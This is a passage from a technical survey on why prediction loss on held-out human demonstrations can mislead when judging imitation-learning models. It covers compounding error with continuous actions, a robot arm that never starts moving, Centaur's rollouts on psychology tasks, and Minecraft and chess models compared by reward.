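For continuous actions, choosing a better loss isn't enough. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied systems that seem easy to control because the effects of any disturbance die out quickly by themselves. Their demonstrator is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its action changes only gradually as the situation changes. They proved that in some such systems, whatever method is used to learn from demonstrations alone, any smooth, deterministic imitator makes larger errors in rollouts than on the recordings,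 by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, and recordings that are not enough to tell which system is real. The corrections that keep one system steady make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be imitation. Whatever the learner chooses, small errors grow in one of the two systems. When the researchers simulated a system of this kind, clones trained with squared error drifted far off course. More elaborate clones did better, but over time all of them did worse than sending no control signal.

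The result doesn't cover imitators that use memory, react abruptly to small changes or vary their randomness with the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread over enough different situations. But if disturbances can grow by themselves, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential error.

Many robotics researchers use *action chunking*, in which the model commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares how much error can grow over H steps in the worst case. Error can multiply by 2^H for a model that considers only the present situation, and by about (k + 1)^(H/k) for one that commits to k actions at a time and predicts all of them well. Over 40 steps, the factor is roughly a trillion for the first model and ten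 million for the second with chunks of four. A model that chooses one action at a time, but bases it on an earlier situation, gets the same improvement. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that changing the loss may be sufficient for discrete actions, but that continuous control needs other remedies.

Another option is to sort the continuous actions into bins, as many robot models based on language-model designs do. This makes log loss finite again, but the rounding introduces an error that no amount of data removes. Cao and Xie proved that the harm from rounding grows only polynomially with the number of steps if disturbances die out and similar situations lead to similar action probabilities.

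A model's results also depend on the machinery that carries out its actions. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026), a robot's controller turns the model's target positions into forces. In the simplest case, the variance of the robot's position error is proportional to the model's squared prediction error multiplied by the ratio of the controller's stiffness to its damping. If a change of settings halves that ratio but makes the squared prediction error 50% larger, the variance still falls by a quarter, so the setting with the lower loss would be the worse one. The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, so it doesn't cover a model that keeps making the same mistake.

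In Overcooked-AI, players choose among six buttons, so the exponential results don't apply and the worst case is the quadratic one. The exponential results are more relevant where actions are continuous, as in robotics and in models of people driving or moving a mouse.

### When no available model matches the demonstrator

The assumption that the demonstrator is among the candidates also matters for buttons. Rohatgi and colleagues found cases where it fails and the best candidate's squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is only ε² (now just a small number, not an error rate), but the candidate with the lowest prediction loss has a squared distance of order ε² × H, up to a constant maximum. If the best candidate's squared distance is 0.001 and a game lasts H = 400 steps, cloning may choose a model whose squared distance is around 0.4.

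Suppose, for example, that 99 of every 100 cooks walk clockwise around a kitchen's central counter for the whole game, and the other walks anticlockwise. A model whose only input is the cook's current position can't distinguish the two kinds of cook. It minimises its loss by giving clockwise a probability of 99% and anticlockwise 1% at every step, for a loss of 0.056. In a rollout of 400 moves, it takes about four steps anticlockwise. Real cooks never change direction, but the model does so in 98.2% of its games.

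A second model gives anticlockwise a probability of 0.001%. Its loss is 0.115, about twice the first model's, because it predicts the rare anticlockwise cooks badly. But 99.6% of its games are exactly like those of the majority. If one step in the wrong direction is enough to jam the kitchen, the second model is nearly perfect despite its higher loss, while the first is nearly useless.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any training method that adds up a score for each step, not just log loss, can incur a penalty that grows in proportion to the number of steps. A method that compares whole runs can avoid the penalty but is impractical to compute.

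In the kitchen example, memory would fix the problem, because one earlier move reveals which way the cook is going. This may be partly why including the history helped Laidlaw and colleagues predict Minecraft players. Sometimes there is no such fix, as when a robot imitates people whose bodies and senses differ from its own. Such a robot is bound to make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that it has to try things out in its environment to learn which ones are serious.

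### From trained agents to people

The demonstrators in both Walker2d experiments were trained agents. One of the few comparable records with human demonstrators comes from a 2019 competition to build programs that play Minecraft. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes a program that was trained to imitate recordings of human players and came fifth of the 40 entrants. Its average reward over 200 games depended on when training stopped, although the team had expected steady improvement. In one case, the average rose from 9.5 to 13.1 between checkpoints. Over the last tenth of training, the loss on the training data stayed close to 1.5.

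This is weaker evidence than the robot experiment. Scores varied a lot from game to game, and most differences between consecutive checkpoints were not statistically significant. The jump to 13.1 was significant, but it was one of the largest among many comparisons, so it may be partly luck. Three networks trained in the same way gave clearer evidence of hidden differences. When the researchers replaced the networks' crafting decisions with fixed rules, the scores rose by 30%, 37% and 92%.

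The guarantees are also harder to apply to people. Human play is random and suboptimal, so the slower rate of learning applies, and most collections of human games are small. Players remember what they were doing, improve with practice and differ from each other, so a policy that depends only on the current situation probably can't represent them. Adding memory or information about the individual player makes it more plausible that one of the candidate policies can, but it also increases the number of candidates and so the amount of data needed.

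People may be better than trained agents at demonstrating how to recover from mistakes. A near-perfect agent rarely gets into trouble, so its recordings contain few recoveries. People take wrong turns and bump into each other, then carry on, so training on their games gives a model some examples of recovery, though only from the kinds of mistakes that people make.

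## Which failures does held-out human data never show?

Held-out recordings show whether a model has merely memorised its training examples. But they usually come from people doing the same task under the same conditions, so they have the same gaps as the training data. If people never get into a situation, no recording of them can show what a model would do there. The model also predicts each action from the recorded history, so it never has to continue from its own past actions.

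### The arm that never moved

Cowling tested how well scores on held-out demonstrations predict what a real robot will do in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026). The task was to pick up a green ball lying between two red ones and drop it in a basket. A person demonstrated the task 225 times by steering a low-cost robot arm by remote control. Cowling held out 25 of the demonstrations for scoring and trained models on 12 to 200 of the others.

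The five model lines come from four families: ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5. Cowling trained two versions of Diffusion Policy, one on the complete demonstrations and one on copies without the idle moments before the person began to move. Cowling scored 82 checkpoints on the held-out demonstrations and ran them on the real arm 930 times. Every run began from the same rest pose, with the balls in one of ten standard layouts, and lasted at most 30 seconds.

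Cowling used *action error* as the score, which is the average difference between the joint positions that the model commands and those that the person commanded in the same situation. Prediction loss wasn't used because the families train on different objectives, so their losses aren't on a common scale.

More demonstrations helped every line on both measures. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 runs after training on 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after training on 100. But among the five lines trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower held-out error tended to do worse on the robot. The rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, whereas a correct ranking would have given −1. The line with the lowest error, Diffusion Policy trained on complete demonstrations, succeeded in 3 of 110 runs.

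The +0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. With only five lines to rank, chance would produce a correlation at least this high one time in 24. The test was also harder for some lines than for others. Cowling averaged each model's error over all the steps that the robot would carry out before planning again: 100 for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. Errors grow the further ahead a model predicts, so Diffusion Policy had the easiest test.

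Only SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared directly. After 200 demonstrations their errors were almost the same, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of runs and π0.5 in 73%.

Most of these failures happened because the arm never left its rest pose. This was the case in 96% of the runs by the Diffusion Policy line with the lowest error, in 47% of SmolVLA's runs, and in none of ACT's or π0.5's. No demonstration contains this failure, because the person always moved.

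The complete demonstrations show the arm at rest for a moment while the person gets ready, and the correct prediction for those frames is to hold still. Suppose this moment lasts one second, or 30 frames of video, and a model predicts one frame at a time. If the model always predicts "stay" when the arm is at rest, it is right on 29 of the 30 frames and wrong on the one where the person starts to move. The average held-out demonstration has about 535 frames, so the mistake affects 0.2% of the data, but a real arm controlled by this model stays at rest for the whole run.

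Cowling compares this to the inertia problem in self-driving cars, where a network learns that a stopped car usually stays stopped. Unlike compounding error, this failure doesn't need an earlier mistake. The run starts where the person's demonstrations started, and the model stays there longer than the person ever did.

The second version of Diffusion Policy tested this explanation. In matched comparisons, cutting the idle moments from the training data raised the success rate from 5% (2 of 40 runs) to 49% (34 of 70), but the held-out scores got slightly worse. Cowling had cut the idle moments from the held-out recordings too, so the two sets of scores come from different frames and aren't strictly comparable. Still, neither set predicted a tenfold improvement.

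Randomness in training also made a large difference. Cowling trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four copies had held-out errors within about 1% of each other, but they got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 runs out of ten runs each.

Part of the problem was that the room was dimmer during the runs than when the person recorded the demonstrations. In brighter light, the Diffusion Policy models trained on complete demonstrations started in 16 of 50 runs, compared with 2 of 50 in dim light. Held-out recordings made in the original light couldn't have shown this either.

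More demonstrations fill some gaps in the training data. With 12 demonstrations, the green ball in a typical held-out recording was 19 mm from the nearest training position, and with 200 it was 5 mm. Recording the same person 200 more times would add many new ball positions, but no examples of an arm that stays at rest.

### What the error did predict

Held-out error predicted success much better once the arm was moving. Among SmolVLA's runs in which the arm started, the rank correlation between a checkpoint's error and its success was −0.81. The correlation between error and how often the arm started was only −0.18. Counting only the runs that started, SmolVLA and π0.5 also had similar success rates (71% and 73%), in line with their similar errors.

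This suggests that the held-out data was misleading about one particular failure rather than in general. But the −0.81 comes from checkpoints trained on different numbers of demonstrations, and more demonstrations improve both scores. Across all runs, held-out error predicted success within a model line about as well as the number of demonstrations alone did. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, Cowling found no significant relationship between held-out error and success. Most checkpoints had only ten runs, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and a weak relationship would have been hard to detect.

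For two of the families, Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, the models' own held-out loss would have been a worse guide than action error. These models learn by removing random noise that the training program adds to demonstrations, and their loss measures how well they remove it. During training, the held-out loss rose to between two and five times its early value, while the error of the actions the models produced stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through. This loss is a different quantity from the log loss in the kitchen experiments, so the result doesn't carry over to them.

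Cowling proposes a test designed for the failure to start. It would show each model the opening frames of the held-out demonstrations, in which the arm is still at rest, and check whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. The test would require no robot, but researchers would think of building it only after they had seen the failure, or at least imagined it.

### Copying the last choice

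A model that sees a person's past actions can also score well by predicting that the person will do the same thing again. The two-option game from the first section, in which the 80% and 20% chances of a payoff swap after 50 trials, shows how well this can work.

Suppose a person plays 100 trials. The person starts on the better option and switches once, five trials after the swap. That puts the person on the better option for 95 trials and on the worse one for five, so the expected share of wins is

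0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%

A *repetition model* pays no attention to wins and losses. It repeats the previous choice with probability 0.99 and switches with probability 0.01. The recording contains 99 transitions from one choice to the next, of which 98 are repeats, so the model's first guess is right 98 times out of 99. Its loss over these transitions is

(98 × (−ln 0.99) + (−ln 0.01)) / 99 = (0.98 + 4.61) / 99 = 0.056

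For comparison, suppose a model follows the payoffs and gives a probability of 0.9 to the person's actual choice every time, including at the switch. The choice it rates most likely is always correct, but its loss is 0.105, almost twice as high.

In a rollout, the repetition model picks its first option at random and then mostly stays with it. At any moment it is equally likely to choose the good option or the bad one, so it wins 50% of the time. In 37% of games it never switches. If the other model kept following the person's pattern of choices 90% of the time, it would win about 72% of the time.

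The repetition model switches about as often as the person, once per game on average, but it switches at random, whereas the person switches because the old option has stopped giving rewards. The difference doesn't show in the recording because, after the person's one switch, the model copies the person's new choice for the remaining 44 transitions.

### Centaur on its own choices

Binz and colleagues adapted a language model, Centaur, to choices from psychology experiments. Before each prediction, Centaur receives a transcript of everything the participant has seen and done so far. Namazova and colleagues tested how well it predicted participants' choices in three tasks. They then ran it on the same tasks in place of a participant, adding its own choices and their outcomes to the transcript.

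One task was the game with the swap after 50 trials, using synthetic data from 32 runs of a Rescorla–Wagner learner. This is a standard formula that estimates each option's reward, updates the estimate after each outcome and favours the option with the higher estimate. Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than a general-purpose version of Llama, the language model on which it is built, but Llama behaved more like the learner in rollouts. Centaur responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it chose the same option almost throughout, and in others it switched back and forth as if at random.

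No person played this version of the game, so the result shows only that Centaur differs from a formula with particular settings. But earlier experiments had found that people switch within several trials of such a swap, so a run in which Centaur never switches also differs from a typical person's.

The horizon task used data from 31 people. The experimenter dictates a participant's first four choices, and the participant then makes either one or six free choices. With six choices left, people more often try the option that currently looks worse, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a Rescorla–Wagner model fitted to the task. When Centaur played by itself, it didn't adjust to the number of choices left, and its share of best choices didn't rise over the six free trials as people's does.

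The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, with data from 375 students. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, using feedback to work out the current rule, which changes without warning. Centaur had no training on this task, and a specialised model was better both at predicting people and at behaving like them. When Centaur played, it made many more errors than people did. It often kept to a rule after negative feedback or dropped one that was working.

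A good prediction score was misleading in two of the three tasks, though the evidence from humans comes only from the horizon task. In the card test, the prediction score correctly favoured the specialised model.

### Where the predictions come from

Two studies tested whether Centaur relies on copying. In one, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) separated the task description from the record of past choices. They found that Centaur could beat specialised models when it had no task description, but did worse than them in other tasks when it had no past choices. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices.

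*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a test on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best, in which the researchers removed everything from the transcript except the choices, recorded as key presses. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. It did significantly better with the full transcript than with the key presses alone, so it was using more than the order of choices.

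People have habits, so a model that ignored their past choices would predict badly. But if a model's own first few choices in a rollout are unlike a person's, relying on them will keep its later choices unlike a person's too.

How a model turns its probabilities into actions also affects its behaviour, but not its loss. If the repetition model always took its most probable action instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities, it would never switch. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports a similar effect in Centaur, which became significantly more repetitive when it always took its most probable action. On average it still learned about as well as people, but its results clustered around two separate levels.

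### The tests by Centaur's authors

Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on its own choices, which they called "a much stronger test" than prediction, and they reported success in three tasks. In the horizon task, Centaur earned about as much as people and had a similar tendency to explore the option it knew less about. In the two-step task, a first choice affects which second choice becomes available. Some people repeat choices that were rewarded, others work out how the steps are connected, and many do both. Centaur's runs showed the same mixture. In a game about predicting what others will do, it correctly predicted people's choices 64% of the time and an artificial agent's 35% of the time. Human participants had also found people easier to predict.

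The two teams therefore disagree about the horizon task, perhaps partly because they measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total points and an estimate, fitted to each set of choices, of how much extra value a player attaches to the less familiar option. Namazova and colleagues looked at the share of best choices on each trial. Two players can earn the same total with different patterns of choices. But the fitted estimate is meant to detect the kind of exploration that Namazova and colleagues found missing, so the difference in measures can't fully explain the disagreement. Resolving it would require applying both analyses to the same simulated games. A basic mistake in running Centaur seems less likely, since Marcel Binz, its first author, gave Namazova and colleagues feedback on how to use and evaluate it.

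The Centaur team doesn't seem to have published a direct reply. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz and many collaborators, 2026) reports that Centaur also predicts people better than its base model in tasks that were not in its training data. That is evidence against simple memorisation, but the test again gave Centaur the participants' own histories, so it doesn't answer the criticism.

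A later paper comes closer to a reply. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, write that fitting people's choices is "a necessary but not sufficient requirement" for a model of cognition, and that the model must also reproduce known effects when it acts by itself. Their new model, CORE, is a small network built around a stack of memory layers. They ran it through simulated versions of 47 experiments and checked for 67 effects that the original studies had reported. CORE reproduced 50 of them. They did the same with versions of CORE from which they had removed one component:

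| Model | Held-out loss per choice | Effects reproduced, out of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE | 0.44 | 50 |
| CORE without forgetting | 0.46 | 42 |
| CORE with a single memory layer | 0.60 | 22 |

Here the loss ranked the three versions correctly but gave little indication of how much they differed. Removing forgetting raised the loss by only 0.02 but eliminated eight effects, mainly ones in which people respond to the current trial or context.

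The single-layer version had lost most of the effects that involve learning during an experiment, yet it also predicted the held-out choices better than Centaur, whose loss was 0.65. That comparison puts Centaur at a disadvantage, since it had trained on only part of this collection and on transcripts in a different format. The count of effects is a lenient test because Binz and Schulz treated an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction, whatever its size.

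Centaur may still be useful as a stand-in for participants in simpler experiments. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used it to simulate 25 participants for each of fifty experiments, and found that theories developed from such data can generalise to people. Participants in those experiments chose between pairs of options presented in a fixed order, so a strange choice by Centaur did not affect which pair came next, whereas a wrong turn in a kitchen changes the situation that follows.

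### Scoring a model on its own history

One remedy is to let the model act, then measure how human its actions look given the history it has produced. In *mini-psych-agent*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for 25 psychological tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network on the choices of hundreds of people. They then had agents based on general-purpose language models do the tasks, and measured how much probability the network gave to each agent's choices. Prediction loss instead measures how much probability the model being evaluated gives to people's choices.

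The researchers also compared how the agents behaved in free play and on a fixed history. On the fixed history, an agent proposed a choice at each step, but the history recorded the choice of the network trained on people instead. The two choices differed 43% to 53% of the time, so in about half the steps the agent had to continue from a choice it wouldn't have made. They tried several ways of giving the agents a memory, and in four of eight comparisons, the way that scored best on the fixed history did not score best in free play.

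In free play, an agent's history consists of its own choices instead of a person's, but a score averaged over single steps can still be misleading. In the N-back task, participants see a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a certain number of places earlier. An agent that always answers "no match" learns nothing, and its accuracy is no better than chance when matches and non-matches count equally. Yet the network gave this agent's answers an average probability (the geometric mean) of 78%, compared with 63% for real people's answers. The agent scores higher because "no match" is usually the most likely human answer, while people sometimes give less likely answers that lower their score.

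An agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna had the same problem in a version of the two-step task. It scored higher than real people, but it repeated its previous first choice 95.8% of the time. The network trained on human data did so 49.5% of the time when it played by itself.

Cao and colleagues therefore also compared the agent's full set of probabilities with the network's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure penalises an agent that always gives the most likely answer. On N-back, the divergence was 0.249 for the agent that always answered "no match" and between 0.042 and 0.197 for the language-model agents with a memory. The researchers could calculate it only for models whose probabilities were available, which excluded GPT-5.6 Luna.

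Both scores depend on a network trained on human histories. When an agent does something that people rarely do, the network has to extrapolate how a person would continue. Cao and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by giving people the agents' histories and recording what they do next.

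## What does comparing rewards reveal that prediction loss misses?

To compare rewards, researchers have the model do the same tasks as people and measure the reward it earns. A model that stands still or gets stuck in a corner earns less, however well it predicts people's recorded actions.

Researchers usually compare average rewards, which can be misleading. Suppose half the pairs of people in a kitchen each deliver three soups and the other half each deliver eleven. A model that always delivers seven matches the average but not any of the pairs, so it helps to compare the spread too. Most tasks also have a maximum reward that any competent player eventually gets close to, so players with similar scores at the end of a long run may have differed greatly in speed. Comparing rewards at several points during the run reveals these differences.

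A difference in reward between a model and people, in either direction, is evidence against the model. If the model earns less, it probably can't do some part of the task or can't recover from its mistakes. If it earns more, as Yang and colleagues' self-play agent does, it lacks the pauses and errors that lower people's rewards.

Cloned models can perform worse or better than the people they imitate. Jacob and colleagues discuss Maia, a family of chess programs that imitate players of different ratings. The version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays hundreds of rating points below them. But the versions trained on the weakest players seem to play better than those players when the programs mostly choose their most probable moves, probably because different players make different mistakes. If three players in ten blunder in some position, each in a different way, a model that always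 plays the most common move won't blunder there.

Researchers can run a model thousands of times, but they often have only a few human games to compare it with. The uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is

standard error = √(s²/n for people + s²/n for the model)

where s is the standard deviation of the reward between runs and n is the number of runs. Suppose s is two soups for both, and there are nine human games and 1,000 rollouts. The standard error is 0.67 soups, almost all of it from the human games. If people averaged seven soups in those games, their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, and more rollouts would not narrow that range. If a few people played all nine games, the range should be wider still, because games by the same person tend to be alike.

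### Eight models of a Minecraft player

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behaviour on both prediction loss and reward. In their version of Minecraft, the player builds a house by following a transparent blueprint. The player earns a point for correctly placing or removing a block and loses one for doing so incorrectly. The share of the house completed is therefore the reward as a percentage of the maximum.

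The researchers recorded 18 episodes by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In nine episodes the person built alone. In the other nine, an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

Two models learned to build by reinforcement learning, without human data. One used PPO, a standard method, with a setting that makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational. The other used AlphaZero, which combines learning with looking ahead. Three models were behaviour clones, one trained on the solo episodes, one on the assisted episodes and one on all 18. The last three each added piKL's search to one of the clones. Each model built 1,000 houses alone. The table gives each model's loss on recordings of people building alone, and the share of the house it had completed at three points in time. For the clones and piKL models, the loss was measured only on held-out episodes.

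| Human model | Loss | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloning, solo episodes | 2.11 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloning, assisted episodes | 2.13 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloning, all episodes | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo episodes | 2.18 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted episodes | 2.25 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
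| piKL, all episodes | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

Both measures rule out the two reinforcement learners. PPO's loss is higher than the loss of about 10 from guessing uniformly among all the game's possible actions.

The measures rank the other models differently. The clone trained on all episodes has the lowest loss, but after ten minutes it has completed only 41% of the house, compared with 80% for people and 75% for the piKL model based on that clone. The piKL model's loss is only 0.09 higher. It gave the person's actions a probability of 14% on average (the geometric mean), and the clone gave them 15%. Anyone choosing by loss would pick the clone, even though the piKL model's building progress is much closer to people's.

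How closely a model's reward matches people's also depends on when the two are compared. After 20 minutes, PPO is five percentage points from people and the best-predicting piKL model is four, so the two models look about equally human. After three minutes, PPO has built more than three times as much as people, while the piKL model is within a percentage point of them.

Two clones can also differ greatly in loss but build at about the same pace. The clones receive the player's previous action as an input. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed this input from the clone trained on all episodes, its loss rose from 1.89 to 2.40, but the share of the house it completed in ten minutes went from 41% to 44%. Knowing the previous action helps a clone predict what people do, as it helped the repetition model, but it doesn't seem to help the clone build.

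The figures for people are much less certain than those for the models. They presumably come from the nine solo episodes. People and models also built different houses, though all the houses came from the same collection. If people's progress after ten minutes had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their true average could be up to about 12 points above or below 80%. The piKL model's 75% would be well within that range, and the clone's 41% would be far outside it.

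### Why search speeds up a cloned builder

Laidlaw and colleagues think the clones are slow because of compounding error. The search in piKL can counteract this by simulating sequences of actions from the builder's current position and checking them against the blueprint, so it can find a useful action even in a situation no recorded player reached.

Search can also change the pace a lot while changing the probabilities only a little, because the pace depends on the share of correct actions minus the share of incorrect ones. Suppose a clone places or removes a block correctly on 30% of steps, does so incorrectly on 15%, and moves or waits on the other 55%. It gains 0.15 points per step on average. With λ = 2, piKL's formula for a single decision changes these shares to 44%, 8% and 48%, which more than doubles the average gain to 0.36 points per step. If a person's shares are 40%, 2% and 58%,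 the loss for predicting which of the three the person does next falls only from 0.87 to 0.80.

In the real experiment, search raised the loss slightly instead of lowering it. This may be because the blueprint doesn't determine the order of work. Dozens of blocks may be equally worth placing next, and searching for reward doesn't predict which one the person will choose.

Jacob and colleagues found that adding search in chess and Go lowered the prediction loss and slightly raised accuracy. With some settings, the program with search beat the clone without search in more than 90% of games and also predicted people's moves better. The small gain in accuracy gave little indication of how much stronger the program had become.

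Better imitation may make search less necessary. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3, an imitation model, predicts the moves of strong chess players better than methods that use search, with its largest gains at the highest skill levels. This result does not measure how well Maia-3 plays.

### Training an assistant with each model

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the eight human models as training partners, using each one to train an assistant with a method called AssistanceZero. The assistant can't see the blueprint, so it learns to predict both the finished house and the builder's next action, then uses those predictions to plan ahead. With a cloned builder as partner, an AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, while the best assistant trained with PPO built 7%.

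Each of the eight assistants then helped each of the eight human models for 100 episodes. The researchers counted how many blocks the human model still had to place or remove. The table shows this count for three of the assistants. The last two columns average the individual results for the three clones and for the three piKL models.

| Assistant's training partner | Median over all eight builders | Helping the clones | Helping the piKL models |
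|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 241 | 189 | 244 |
| PPO | 227 | 187 | 228 |
| Cloning, all episodes | 201 | 162 | 205 |
| piKL, all episodes | 182 | 162 | 182 |

The median share of the house completed was between 87% and 89% in all four cases, so the lower counts don't come from leaving houses unfinished.

The assistant trained with PPO saved the fewest actions of the three. A builder that finishes most of the house in three minutes probably gives an assistant little practice at helping someone slower. Laidlaw and colleagues take the poor results of the assistants trained with PPO and AlphaZero as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational.

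They concluded that the piKL models produce the best assistants overall, but the advantage over cloning depends on the builder being helped. When the builder is a clone, the assistants trained with the clone and with piKL save it the same number of actions. The assistant trained with piKL does better mainly when the builder is also a piKL model, as three of the eight builders in the test were. So a test among human models can't determine which training partner is best without other evidence about which models resemble people. Real players build at about the same speed as the piKL models, which is some evidence that those models resemble people.

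Laidlaw and colleagues then tested assistants with 16 new participants. Each participant built the same house five times, the first time for practice. In the other four rounds, whose order varied, they built alone, with the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all episodes, with an assistant trained to imitate the expert helper in the recordings, and with an expert human. The researchers did not tell participants which assistant they had.

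Participants rated the piKL-trained assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert human 4.0, with margins of 0.3 to 0.5 points. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than when building alone.

The piKL model had ranked the two AI assistants in the same order. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the imitation-trained assistant saved it about four of its 245 actions, and the other assistant saved it about 65. This supports using the piKL model to test assistants, although the difference was so large that a worse model of human behaviour might have shown it too.

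The study provides no direct evidence that matching people's pace makes a model a better training partner. Participants never tried an assistant trained with a clone or with PPO, so nobody knows whether they would have liked it less.

### Did tuning produce the match?

Since piKL seeks reward by design, it is no surprise that it earns more than the clone. Whether it earns as much as people depends on how strongly it searches. The strength is set by a number, c, that determines how closely the search follows the clone. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for three values, all for the piKL model based on all 18 episodes:

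| Value of c | Loss | After 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (strongest search) | 2.28 | 39% | 82% | 92% |
| 30 | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| 50 (weakest search) | 1.91 | 21% | 65% | 88% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

They chose 30 partly because it closely matched people's performance, so the match is weak evidence that piKL works the way people do.

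However, tuning doesn't explain the gap between the clone and the piKL models. Even the weakest search completed 65% of the house in ten minutes, compared with 41% for the clone, and the search's loss was only 0.02 higher. Whichever of the three values is used, models with similar losses can differ greatly in pace.

A fairer test would choose c using some of the players and compare the model with the rest. Another would check behaviour that played no part in the choice, such as how often a builder places a wrong block or how it responds to help. The response to help may be a problem. On recordings of people with an assistant, the piKL model's loss is 2.20 and the clone's is 1.99, a gap more than twice as large as on solo recordings. This may be because piKL plans as if the other player will do nothing. The researchers matched piKL's pace to that of people building alone, but as a training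 partner it always builds with an assistant.

A chess experiment is less open to the tuning objection. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie on 91 million human games to predict moves, thinking times and results. One version also searches, and it looks further ahead in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. The researchers set the average search at 50 simulated continuations per move and took the other search settings from AlphaZero, so they did not tune the search to match human strength.

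Allie predicted people's moves about equally well with and without adaptive search (55.9% and 55.7%). To measure Allie's strength, Zhang and colleagues had several versions of it and a version of Maia play 7,483 online games against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600. With adaptive search, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points. A player with that advantage would expect to score about 57%, so the games were fairly even. Allie without search matched its opponents much less well, and so did a version that used the same effort on every move. Seeking reward therefore doesn't automatically bring a program to the human level.

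### What the comparison requires

The rules of a game define the reward, but many tasks people do with an AI assistant have no such rules. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests programs that simulate the users of AI assistants. In maths tutoring, where problems have correct answers, it checks whether the simulated user gets a problem right when the real user did. This is stricter than comparing averages, because simulated and real users could both get 60% of the problems right but succeed on different ones. Writing a document has no correct answer, so the comparison relies on a language model's ratings, which can be wrong.

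Comparing rewards also requires an environment in which the model can act. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote a simulator that runs about 100 times faster than Minecraft, which made it practical for eight models to build 1,000 houses each. Where no good simulator exists, researchers need live trials, such as Cowling's 930 runs on a real robot arm. Testing Allie required thousands of human opponents, because its results in chess depend on who it plays.

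Finally, the people in the comparison should be about as skilled as those the model is meant to represent. A model that matches the average of a beginner and an expert may match neither. Chess players have ratings, so researchers can compare a model with players of one level at a time, but the Minecraft study averaged over its five players.

The amount of search that best predicts human play also seems to depend on skill. Jacob and colleagues needed a stronger search to best predict chess players rated around 1900 than those rated around 1100 or 1500, perhaps because stronger players plan further ahead. *Matilda* (2026) found a similar pattern in Go. Adding search to an imitation model barely changed its accuracy in predicting strong amateurs, but raised it by about two percentage points for professionals. A search strength tuned to match experts could therefore make a model of beginners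 play too well.

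## How can a model earn a human's reward without acting like a human?

The reward of a run is a single number, so very different runs can earn the same reward. In a 400-step kitchen game, one cook has about 10^311 possible sequences of actions. The reward is a multiple of 20 and seldom exceeds a few hundred points, so each reward corresponds to an enormous number of different runs.

The toy cook waits on half the steps and makes the useful move on the rest. Model C never waits, but makes the useful move with probability 0.5 and otherwise bumps into a counter, which changes nothing. Both cooks therefore make progress on a random half of their steps, so they have the same probability of delivering any given number of soups. If a soup takes 20 useful moves, each cook delivers nine or ten soups in 95% of 400-step games. Comparing the spread of rewards, or the rewards partway through the game,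 doesn't distinguish them either, because those distributions also match exactly.

Model C's prediction loss is infinite, because it gives waiting a probability of zero. Suppose a milder version waits with probability 0.01 and bumps into the counter with probability 0.49. Its loss is

½ × (−ln 0.01) + ½ × (−ln 0.5) = ½ × 4.61 + ½ × 0.69 = 2.65

That is much worse than random guessing (1.79), but the rewards still match exactly. In this kitchen, the reward depends only on how often a model makes the useful move. A model can split the other half of its probability between waiting and the useless moves in any way without changing its reward, so its loss can be anything from 0.69 upwards.

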